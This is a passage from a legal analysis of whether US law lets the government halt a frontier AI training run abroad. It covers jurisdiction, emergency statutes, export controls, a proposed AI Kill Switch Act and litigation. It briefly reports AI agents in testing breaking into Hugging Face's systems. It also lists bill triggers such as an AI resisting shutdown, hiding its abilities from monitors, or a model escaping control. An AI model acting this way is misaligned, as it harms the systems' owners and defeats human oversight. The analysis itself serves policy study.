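But the protective principle is narrow. It typically covers offenses that foreigners commit abroad against the state or its official functions, such as espionage, counterfeiting its currency and plotting to break its immigration laws. The European Community, relying on an older American Restatement, limited the principle to acts that developed legal systems generally recognize as crimes. An ordinary commercial training run is neither a crime nor an act against the United States, even if the model might prove dangerous.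 The United States would have a much stronger claim under the principle if the operators were building a tool to attack American networks or had stolen the model.

Section 402 covers conduct that has a substantial effect in the state's territory whether or not anyone intended it, so the effects principle does not require hostility. The problem is whether the effect is direct enough, because a model on a disk in Narvik has no effect in Ohio until someone releases, steals or uses it, or until it escapes its operators' control. The company could argue that the later event would cause the harm, and that the United States could regulate that event instead.

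The answer would depend on the evidence. If an earlier checkpoint had already broken into American computers during testing, officials could point to an effect that had happened and would probably happen again. If they had only a forecast based on the amount of computation, they would find it much harder to call the effect foreseeable. Crossing a threshold of 10^27 operations does not show that a particular model will cause harm, though the threshold might be a sensible precaution. On either ground, a halt limited to a specific dangerous run would be easier to defend than a ban on every large run by an American-owned company.

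Under the effects principle, international law might let Congress regulate a training run at Narvik because of its effects in Ohio. But after *Abitron*, the president would still need a statute that clearly applied abroad.

Governments have wide freedom to decide what threatens their security, but they must do so in good faith. A World Trade Organization panel held in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that states may generally define their own essential security interests, but may not relabel trade interests as security interests to escape treaty obligations. The panel was applying a trade agreement, not the customary law of jurisdiction, but other governments would probably judge a US order to halt training by a similar standard. If the president offered to lift the order in return for lower Norwegian tariffs, few would believe that it was really about the model.

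### What the chip rules show

The foreign direct product rule, an American export control, restricts some goods made abroad using American technology or in factories that depend on American equipment, regardless of who owns the manufacturer. From 1959 until 2019, it mainly covered military products and satellites and caused little controversy. In 2020, the first Trump administration began using it to keep a much wider range of goods from the Chinese technology company Huawei. Later administrations applied it to many more companies.

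The United States has claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made goods because of the machines used to make them. In a case against Seagate, a disk-drive maker incorporated in Ireland, the company's factory in Singapore had coated disks with machines that were products of controlled American technology. The drives normally needed no license, but US officials treated their sale to Huawei as a violation because of those machines. The European Community had rejected this kind of jurisdiction in 1982, arguing that technology has no nationality.

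In late 2025, the Commerce Department issued an "affiliates rule" that extended restrictions on listed companies to businesses in which they owned at least half, including businesses in allied countries. The rule used ownership mainly to identify buyers that sellers had to avoid, so it is weaker evidence for a power to command subsidiaries. The administration soon suspended the rule for a year in a deal with China, which agreed to halt its new controls on rare earth metals. The administration later said it intended to bring the rule into force in November 2026.

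The deal supports critics' claim that Washington uses security rules as leverage in negotiations. But China's own controls would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, which makes it harder for Beijing to argue that regulation based on origin is always illegal. If more countries adopt such rules, customary law may slowly come to permit them. So far, powerful states claim this authority and companies often obey, but that does not show that most governments consider the claims lawful. The chip rules also restrict sales to particular buyers, whereas a halt order would stop a company from using its own machines in a friendly country.

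### What a breach would mean in an American court

A developer could not defeat a halt order simply by proving that it violated international law. If Congress has clearly authorized something that customary international law forbids, American judges must follow the statute, though the United States would still be responsible to the other country for the breach. In *The Paquete Habana* (1900), the Supreme Court suggested that a controlling act of the executive can displace customary international law in American courts, so a president could argue that a formal halt order is such an act. The president would still need authority from a statute or the Constitution to bind the company.

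International law is more useful to the developer when the statute is ambiguous. In *Murray v. The Charming Betsy* (1804), Chief Justice Marshall wrote that courts should not interpret a statute to violate the law of nations if another interpretation is possible. Congress had banned trade with France by people who lived in the United States or were under its protection, and an American warship seized the schooner *Charming Betsy* under that law. Its owner, Jared Shattuck, had been born in Connecticut but had become a Danish subject in the Caribbean. The Supreme Court held that the ban did not cover him.

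The case is useful to a Norwegian subsidiary because the justices did not let Shattuck's American origins outweigh his allegiance to Denmark. The subsidiary would ask a court to read IEEPA's phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" similarly. If international law assigns a company to the country where it is incorporated, the phrase should not cover a Norwegian company just because Americans own it.

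This argument is separate from the presumption against extraterritoriality. Ryngaert explains that the presumption grew out of the *Charming Betsy* rule but now depends on what Congress intended and applies even when no foreign law conflicts with the American one. A court could therefore find that IEEPA applies abroad and still use *Charming Betsy* to decide whom it covers there.

The government would answer that the rule matters only if the government's reading of the statute would violate international law, and that decades of American practice and uneven European protest leave this uncertain. It could also rely on the history of IEEPA's phrase. A judge might accept those arguments in a case about Iran, but they are weaker for a training run in Norway, where the order would override an ally's authority over its own territory. The developer would have much less to argue against an order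 telling the parent to withdraw its American code and engineers, because international law plainly allows that.

Norway would struggle to find a court that could hear its complaint. Under *Barcelona Traction*, Norway can bring a claim for a company incorporated there, but the United States stopped accepting the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction after Nicaragua sued it there in the 1980s. Sovereign immunity would normally block a suit in an American court. Norway could protest, or forbid the subsidiary to obey. If it shared the US government's fears about the model, and Norwegian law gave it the power, it could also order the company to stop training. Nobody would then need to settle whether American ownership gave the United States authority over the subsidiary.

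## Does any other law give an express power to halt AI training?

No US law in force in December 2026 expressly lets the president or an agency stop an AI training run, at home or abroad. Lawyers who doubted that the Defense Production Act or IEEPA would support a halt order could consider export control law, the president's constitutional authority, and two older emergency statutes. Each might interrupt part of a run at a foreign site in some circumstances, but only export control law has so far made an AI company withdraw a model.

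### Wartime control of foreign property

Section 5(b) of the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, the basis of the Cuba embargo, is worded much like IEEPA, so it could let the president forbid an American developer from using Nscale's chips at Narvik. Section 5(b) could also let him take ownership of foreign property, which IEEPA allows in much narrower circumstances. American officials would still need Norway's consent to take possession of machines there.

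But presidents can now use section 5(b) for a new purpose only in wartime. Under the act, a war begins when Congress declares it, so an undeclared conflict would probably not be enough. Congress last declared war in 1942. Even in a declared war, a developer could raise the same objections as under IEEPA, about foreign interests in property and the exemption for information.

### Closing communications facilities

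Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) lets the president close communications facilities without a declaration of war. He can close radio stations if he proclaims a national emergency. If he proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he can also close "any facility or station for wire communication". Congress added the power over wire communication in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

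The act defines wire communication to include the facilities and services that support it. Government lawyers could argue that this covers a training cluster because its chips constantly send each other signals by wire. But that reading would also cover any office with a computer network, and a court would probably want clearer evidence that Congress meant to let the president close so much of the economy.

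The act covers foreign communications that begin or end in the United States, but that doesn't give the president power over a building in Narvik, Norway. He could close the American end of the connection to the site. Engineers in California would then lose access to the training job and couldn't send the command to cancel it, while software at the site could keep it running. Closing the connection would also cut off everyone else who used the same cable.

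### The president acting alone

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. An order to halt AI training would stop a company's work rather than keep it going, but it would also involve a president taking control of a private business without Congress's permission.

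Courts now rely mostly on Justice Jackson's separate opinion. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's wishes. Truman's position was weak because in 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize businesses in labor disputes and had decided against it.

Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden a halt to AI training, so an order without a statute would fall into Jackson's uncertain middle category. The government's best precedent is *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). The president had suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran as part of the settlement that ended the hostage crisis. The Supreme Court found no statute that specifically allowed this, but upheld it because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments and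 Congress had accepted the practice. Presidents have no similar history of stopping private research.

The president has more constitutional authority in foreign affairs than at home, but it mostly concerns dealings with other governments and the use of the armed forces. He could ask Norway to stop a training run or, in an extreme case, order a military strike on a site being used to attack the United States. Neither power would let a US court fine a Delaware company for refusing to stop a training run.

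### Export notices and the withdrawal of two Claude models

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the permanent law behind the rule that led Americans to leave Chinese chip plants. It also lets the Commerce Department require licenses to send goods, software and technology abroad, or to pass them on once they are there. Under its regulations, Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it a notice. In August 2022, it used such notices to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China, about six weeks before it published a general rule.

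The act therefore clearly applies abroad, but it controls where items are sent and some kinds of help from Americans, not computation itself. Commerce could tell a developer that it needed a license to send unpublished training code or a checkpoint to Narvik, even to its own branch. It could also restrict technical help from California. But if the code and data were already in Norway, the machines could keep running.

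Commerce has come closest to regulating training itself in guidance from May 2025. Commerce warned Americans that they might need a license to provide computing power for training a model if they knew a Chinese company would use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The guidance wouldn't cover an American company training a commercial model for its own customers.

Commerce's use of export controls in June 2026 looked much more like a halt order. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), describes the events. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On June 12, Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. The company couldn't sort its users by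 nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It then trained a filter to block the way around its safeguards that had worried officials, and restored access in stages, ending on July 1.

The June directive stopped people from using finished models, not a training run. A similar directive about an unfinished model could still seriously disrupt work at a foreign site, because most of the technicians there would be foreign nationals. The company might have to move the run to Texas and staff it with Americans. But the June directive is a weak precedent. The government never published it, and Perez points out that its legal basis is unknown. Anthropic complied but disputed the need for it, and the episode ended without settling whether export law allowed it.

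### Forty laws and policies on AI

Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, including laws, government policies and companies' own rules. Only seven have binding requirements about stopping a system. He found no AI-specific instrument in the United States that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. State AI laws require companies to report, assess or disclose risks, and the more ambitious federal bills have not passed.

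His survey is good evidence that no express power exists, although he focused on ways to stop AI systems already in use rather than training. His conclusion about the United States covers only laws written for AI, so it doesn't rule out using a general statute, as Commerce did in June.

Perez then examined 1,213 recorded incidents of harm involving AI. In about 80 percent of them, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 58 were by government order. In 632 cases, a stop would have been possible if not for a legal or institutional gap (506 cases) or a technical one (126 cases).

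Two language models did the initial coding and agreed only about 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible, so the exact split is uncertain. For physical harms and for systems that act on their own, the obstacle was more often a lack of technology. A training run is more like the cases where the obstacle was legal, because an engineer can already cancel it within minutes.

### The executive order and the unpublished framework

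On June 2, 2026, ten days before the directive to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary process for reviewing advanced AI models before release. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the process covers. Developers who take part give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the order does not define. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Just Security, the White House also added a statement that the process was not mandatory.

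That statement, in section 3(c), denies any intention to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It covers developing models as well as releasing them, so officials could not use the review process to require permission for a training run. But it limits only what that section authorizes, so it did not prevent Commerce from using export controls later that month.

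An executive order can direct federal officials, but it can bind a private company only if a statute or the Constitution supports it. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026), the law professor J. Benton Heath notes that this order invokes no statute. He thinks courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system with no plausible basis in statute. None of the provisions that Heath and Perez describe depends on where a company trains its model. A developer could submit a model trained at Narvik or refuse without breaking the law.

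Officials finished a more detailed framework for the reviews in August and kept it secret. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that only companies that might take part would see it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unpublished in mid-October, so outsiders could not check which models it covered or whether it mentioned foreign sites.

Critics think the framework is voluntary in name only. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released the model widely in July, after the administration reportedly approved the release. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the technology think tank FAI, also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system.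 A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The critics are probably right that OpenAI felt pressure, since it had just seen what happened to its main rival. But this kind of pressure works best on a company that wants to release a model. A developer that is still training one, or plans to use it only internally, has less reason to give in.

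### An accord without legal force

On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a separate accord (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of its board review the results. The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to aim for a first committee meeting by January 31, 2027 (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

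The accord gives the government no power to stop anything. Trump called it "morally binding", and its text suggests that Congress or regulators might later turn the steps into law. None of the reported steps distinguishes between American and foreign sites. The reported signers do not include Nscale, G42 or Microsoft, which is renting the capacity at Narvik and Sines.

The Federal Trade Commission can sue over deceptive or unfair business practices, so it could act against a company that falsely told customers it was following the accord. Its statute expressly covers some foreign practices that are likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States. In 2021, the commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face-recognition models after accusing it of misleading users about their photos. But to stop training abroad, the commission would have to show deception or unfairness,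 and a judge might not accept that training a risky model is unfair to consumers before the model has hurt anyone.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, House members Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create an express shutdown power. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

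The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the secretary of homeland security issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Any of the following would count as an incident if it happened outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down the system
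- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- an AI system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Under the bill, officials could issue an order if an AI system disabled its own monitoring, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. But they could not act on a forecast that a model would become dangerous. The bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began during a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

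The secretary could order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. It could also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

The bill never mentions training. It applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developing the system must also have required computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A new model in training has no customers or revenue, so it would normally fall outside these definitions. The secretary might have a better argument for stopping further training of a model already on sale. The bill also requires the department to update the definitions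 every year, but a rule covering unreleased models might go further than Congress intended.

The bill is also weak on foreign sites. It expressly lets officials investigate outside the United States, "consistent with applicable law", but the provision on shutdown orders has no similar phrase. A company could argue that Congress considered other countries and chose to cover only investigations there. The government would answer that the order tells an American company to use a shutdown capability that the bill requires it to maintain, and that the company can do so from California. This argument is stronger than the government's under the Defense Production Act, but the government wouldn't need it if the bill expressly applied shutdown orders to foreign sites.

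In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected chair of the House Democratic Caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Relying on existing powers or asking Congress

The Trump administration has so far preferred existing powers and voluntary agreements to a new statute. Existing powers can be used quickly. Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable, according to an Axios report that Perez cites, and Congress could not have written a law in that time. A detailed statute might also fail to anticipate the next emergency. Companies can slow down voluntarily, too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the day of the accord that pacing its progress included "sometimes not training a model".

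Rep. Ted Lieu wants the government to have clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models (*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Anthropic took a similar position when it objected to the June directive, accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear".

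The Center for American Progress article acknowledges that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its greater concern is what a president could do in secret, such as favoring a company in which his family had invested. It recommends that Congress consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Heath raises the related concern that large companies with access to the White House may prefer deals to rules.

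Perez would give officials emergency authority over computing infrastructure as well as developers. If a developer refused to cancel a training run at Narvik, officials could order Microsoft to cut off the developer's access. He also wants the law to specify what evidence justifies a stop and when the system may restart, because a mistaken stop can do harm too.

The case for legislation is stronger for sites abroad than for sites in the US. A president using existing powers would also have to persuade the courts that those powers apply abroad, and a company could keep training while the courts decided. If Congress expressly authorized the order, the president would be in the strongest category of Justice Jackson's Youngstown framework. If the statute also clearly covered foreign sites, it would overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality.

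Asking Congress for this power also carries a risk. If members voted down an amendment letting the government stop training runs, a developer could compare a later order to Truman's seizure of the steel mills. A bill that expired in committee would be much weaker evidence of what Congress wanted, since most bills end that way.

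## How would a court review and enforce a halt order?

If a developer ignored a halt order for a training run at Narvik, the Justice Department could ask a federal judge to enforce it. The judge could order any company or person under the court's authority to stop the run, and punish disobedience with fines or jail. The developer might also go to court first and ask a judge to suspend the order. In either case, the first few weeks could decide the dispute, because the run might finish before any judge reached a final decision.

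### A bank account in Montevideo

The Supreme Court approved a similar order in *United States v. First National City Bank* (1965). Omar, S.A., a Uruguayan company, had made large profits trading through New York brokers. When American tax officials investigated, Omar's lawyer warned that it would probably sell its holdings and send the money abroad. By October 1962, when the officials demanded about $19 million, most of the money had gone, some of it apparently to the Montevideo branch of First National City, a New York bank. A federal judge in New York ordered the bank to freeze whatever it held for Omar in Montevideo.

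The Supreme Court upheld the freeze 7–2. Justice Douglas wrote that the bank had "actual, practical control over its branches", and that a court with authority over the bank could order it to freeze property it controlled anywhere. This reasoning fits case 1, where an American company runs the data center as a foreign branch. It fits case 4 too, because the tenant's engineers in California control the job even though they don't own the machines.

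But nobody had shown that the freeze would violate Uruguayan law, and the trial judge had offered to change the order if it did. Justice Harlan, dissenting, agreed that the court could force the bank to obey but thought "naked power" was not enough to justify the order. He cited an older case in which Judge Learned Hand had overturned part of a Vermont judge's order because it provided for cutting timber in Maine. A developer could similarly argue that an American judge should hesitate to manage a building in Norway.

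The decision concerns only how a court can enforce an existing legal duty. US tax law already covered Omar's alleged profits in New York, but a halt order would first have to be valid under a US statute.

### Would the reasoning cover a subsidiary?

Douglas notes in a footnote to his opinion that the bank's branches were not separate corporations. A wholly owned Norwegian subsidiary is a separate corporation, so the decision does not directly cover case 2. The government could cite the passage on practical control and argue that a parent able to cancel its subsidiary's training jobs from California controls them at least as well as the bank controlled its branch. The developer would answer that a parent controls a subsidiary through directors who have duties under Norwegian law.

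A judge could avoid much of this argument by ordering the parent to do only what it can do itself, such as revoking access to its code and voting to replace the subsidiary's directors. Under the federal rules, an injunction also binds a party's officers and agents, and anyone who knows about it and actively helps the party break it. So the parent couldn't ask its subsidiary to finish the run on its behalf, but a subsidiary that continued independently would be harder to punish.

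### Penalties and injunctions under the Defense Production Act

Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. General sentencing law allows larger fines for companies, but prosecutors would have to win a criminal case first. Prison might worry an executive, but a $10,000 fine would matter little to a company renting a cluster for hundreds of millions of dollars.

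The government would do better to seek an injunction under section 706. If the president thinks someone has violated the act or is about to, the government can apply to a court, which "shall" grant an injunction or other order once the government proves this. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), however, the Supreme Court read nearly identical wording in a wartime price-control law as leaving judges some discretion. The justices held that a judge did not have to issue an injunction against a department store that had overcharged by mistake and corrected its practices.

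Once a judge issues an injunction, fines for contempt can grow until the company obeys. Disobeying a judge is also riskier than disobeying the president. A developer that thought a halt order was illegal could defy the president and raise that defense at trial, but after an injunction, it would have to obey while it appealed. In 1946, the United Mine Workers continued a strike at coal mines the government had seized, despite a court's restraining order. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the union could be guilty of criminal contempt even if a higher court later found the order invalid. It reduced the union's $3.5 million fine to $700,000 and made the rest due only if the union still didn't comply.

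IEEPA has no equivalent of section 706. The Justice Department could ask a court to use its general power to stop violations of federal law, or rely on IEEPA's much heavier penalties.

### Protection for companies that obey

A cloud company that shut down a customer's training run to obey a halt order would probably break its contract, but section 707 of the Defense Production Act would protect it in American courts. Congress exempted that section from the act's expiry date. IEEPA similarly protects people who act in good faith under its orders.

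Section 707 gives companies a defense against liability but does not entitle them to reimbursement from the government. Chemical companies that had made Agent Orange for the military settled veterans' lawsuits and then sought to recover the money from the government. In *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that a defense against liability did not imply reimbursement. If a Norwegian court made Microsoft compensate a customer for a halted training run, Microsoft could not rely on section 707 to recover the money from the US government.

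The protection may cover some informal requests. In the 1970s, Eastern Air Lines sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late. A federal appeals court allowed the manufacturer to argue that officials had informally pressed it to prioritize military production for the Vietnam War. A company that paused a training run after a phone call from the Pentagon could cite that case, but it would be safer with a written order.

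### How long the Jupiter order took

The Justice Department has recently enforced one presidential order under the Defense Production Act in court, and enforcement took most of a year. The order concerned Jupiter Systems, an American company whose products show many video feeds on a wall of screens. The US military and critical infrastructure operators use these products. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter in 2020 without notifying the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the interagency body that screens such deals.

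President Trump prohibited the purchase on July 8, 2025, under section 721 of the act, and gave Suirui 120 days to sell. CFIUS extended the deadline, but Suirui did not sell. The Justice Department sued on February 9, 2026. It called the suit the first to enforce an order under section 721, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice’s First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026). On May 26, a federal judge in Washington put Jupiter under a receiver, an outsider who runs a company under a court's supervision.

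Suirui thus kept control for more than ten months after the president's order, including 106 days after the government sued. In 106 days, the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could perform nearly 2 × 10^27 operations.

A court could handle a halt order faster. Much of the delay came from the government's attempt to get a voluntary sale, and selling a company takes longer than canceling a training job. Officials worried about a training run would probably ask for a restraining order on the first day, but they would need evidence of the danger. *Jupiter Out of Orbit* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the judge accepted the president's findings as unreviewable but still required the government to prove that it would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. The government had to prove that Suirui's control created a continuing risk, but not that Suirui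 had misused Jupiter's technology.

That is encouraging for a government that fears what a model might do. However, both sides in the Jupiter case agreed that section 721 bars courts from reviewing the president's findings. Title I and IEEPA have no such bar, so a developer could ask the judge to review whether the order fit the statute.

The Jupiter receivership also suggests how a judge might deal with a developer that refused to obey. A receiver running a Delaware company could tell its engineers to cancel a training run anywhere, although Norway would not have to recognize the receiver's authority over a subsidiary there. The remedy would be drastic. Jupiter's receiver projected in a June 17 report that the company would run out of cash by mid-July, according to Freshfields. Suirui has appealed the receiver's appointment.

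### Who could sue, and how quickly?

A developer that received a halt order could clearly sue, since it would lose money and the use of its machines. Its cloud provider could probably sue too. Users might have a case if the order cut off an existing service, as in *Marland v. Trump*, which video makers won. People who only hoped to use an unfinished model would have a much weaker case.

The developer would normally sue the commerce secretary or another official carrying out the order, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenging agency action, does not cover the president. Neither Title I nor IEEPA sends such cases to a special court, so a California company could sue near its headquarters.

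In an urgent case, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing from the other side. An order issued without hearing from the other side normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for a similar period. To keep a halt order suspended for longer, the developer would need a preliminary injunction, which would require showing that it was likely to win, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that an injunction was fair and in the public interest. In 2020, Judge Nichols blocked the first TikTok prohibition hours before it would have taken effect.

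Timing would put pressure on the judge. If the judge suspended the halt order for two months, the developer might finish the model, leaving nothing to decide. But keeping the order in force for that long would give the government much of what it wanted, even if it later lost. The judge could compromise by letting training continue on the condition that the developer did not release the model, but that would not help if officials feared that the model would be stolen or escape during training.

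The government could also show the judge classified evidence that the developer wasn't allowed to see, which IEEPA expressly permits. Judges rarely question a president's decision that an emergency exists, and they are reluctant to reject predictions about national security. They are more willing to decide what a statute means, as the Supreme Court did when it ended the emergency tariffs.

### Anthropic's two lawsuits

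Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that AI companies can get a ruling quickly and that judges can react differently to the same events. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, President Trump told every federal agency on February 27, 2026, to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. He made the formal designations on March 3 under two procurement statutes.

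Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because they rested on different statutes. On March 9, it sued in San Francisco over one and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, over the other. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude.

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since it could not recover its losses from the government. But they described this as financial harm to "a single private company" and thought it mattered less than the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. They did not decide who was right about the law and scheduled a hearing for May 19.

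On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that officials had punished the company for criticizing the government, denied it a fair procedure and misused the statute. The government's whole explanation was in a four-page memorandum. Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had treated the company as essential to national security when he threatened to use the Defense Production Act days before the designation, and the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company after the designation.

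The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on September 25, by two votes to one. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority said the Pentagon deserved "more deference" on national security. The majority held that a company could be a supply-chain risk without a hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant the statute for deliberate subversion.

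On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit.

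Both courts gave their first rulings within about a month but took more than five months to reach their main decisions. A developer could therefore hope for quick temporary relief, but might have to plan its training without knowing whether that relief would last.

The D.C. Circuit's April ruling gives only limited support for a halt order, because the court's concern was that it not force the military to keep dealing with a supplier it no longer trusted. A halt order would stop a company's own work, perhaps for customers with no connection to the military. But if officials had good evidence that the model could attack power grids, the public interest in stopping it could be greater than the Pentagon's interest in choosing a supplier. A developer might draw on Lin's ruling to challenge that evidence. If the president called a model too dangerous to finish while federal agencies were negotiating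 to use it, the developer could question whether he really believed it.

### Is training a form of speech?

Anthropic won its First Amendment claim in San Francisco because officials had retaliated against its public statements. Judge Lin did not have to decide whether a model or its training counts as speech. A developer ordered to stop a run soon after criticizing the president could make the same claim. It would have to show that its criticism was a substantial reason for the order, and the government would then have to prove that it would have issued the order anyway. That would be easier to prove if the order applied to every run above the same threshold.

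Without evidence of retaliation, the developer would have to argue that training itself is expression. Its best-known precedent on computer code involves Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wrote an encryption program in the early 1990s. The State Department treated the program as a weapon and required a license to publish it abroad. In 1996, a federal judge in California held that source code, the form that programmers write and read, is speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999, but its opinion is not binding because the court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the court could do so.

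*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. People can read and discuss an algorithm, whereas the weights are mostly instructions to a machine. On this view, an order to stop researchers from publishing a training method would be much harder to defend than one to stop a cluster from running it.

The government could cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still let a judge ban its distribution, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. The Supreme Court had gone further in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), when it let officials close a New York bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The closure also stopped the sale of books, but the law was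 aimed at conduct unrelated to them. Government lawyers would similarly describe a training run as industrial activity.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court gave developers a newer argument. Florida and Texas had restricted how social media companies could remove or rank users' posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a company expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own standards. A developer could argue that it makes similar choices when it selects training data and teaches a model what to refuse. Rozenshtein notes, however, that several justices doubted how far the principle extends to algorithms. Justice Barrett, for example, questioned whether a company still expresses its own views when it leaves the choices to an AI system.

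Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that prevent speech before it happens. If training counted as speech, a developer would argue that a halt order was a prior restraint because it would prevent the model from producing any output. The government would reply that it was restricting a system that could do much more than produce speech. That reply would be much weaker if officials stopped the run because they disliked the political views in earlier versions' output.

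Training through a foreign subsidiary could also weaken a First Amendment challenge. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if closely affiliated with American ones. A Norwegian subsidiary could not rely on the First Amendment for its work in Narvik, so its American parent would have to show that the order restricted the parent's own speech.

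### Due process and compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it deprives someone of property. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied that rule to a presidential order on national security. President Obama had ordered Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, to sell wind farm projects it had bought in Oregon, near airspace the Navy used. The court held that officials should have told Ralls why they objected, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

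The decision gave Ralls a better procedure but no right to keep the wind farms. CFIUS now sends companies letters describing its concerns, and the judge in the Jupiter case found that these letters had probably given Suirui enough information. A developer might therefore get a few days to answer the government's evidence and still have to stop its training run.

The government would argue that it could not wait for a hearing when a model was about to become dangerous. Courts have long allowed officials to act first and hold a hearing afterward in real emergencies, such as when they remove unsafe food from sale. But in the Anthropic case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing. Officials who had watched a training run for two months before ordering it to stop would have trouble explaining why they could not have warned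 the developer sooner.

The Fifth Amendment also requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A developer paying $400 million a year for a cluster would waste about $100 million in rent during a three-month halt, and might lose much more if a rival released a better model first. The developer could seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but that would not restart the run, since the usual remedy for a taking is money.

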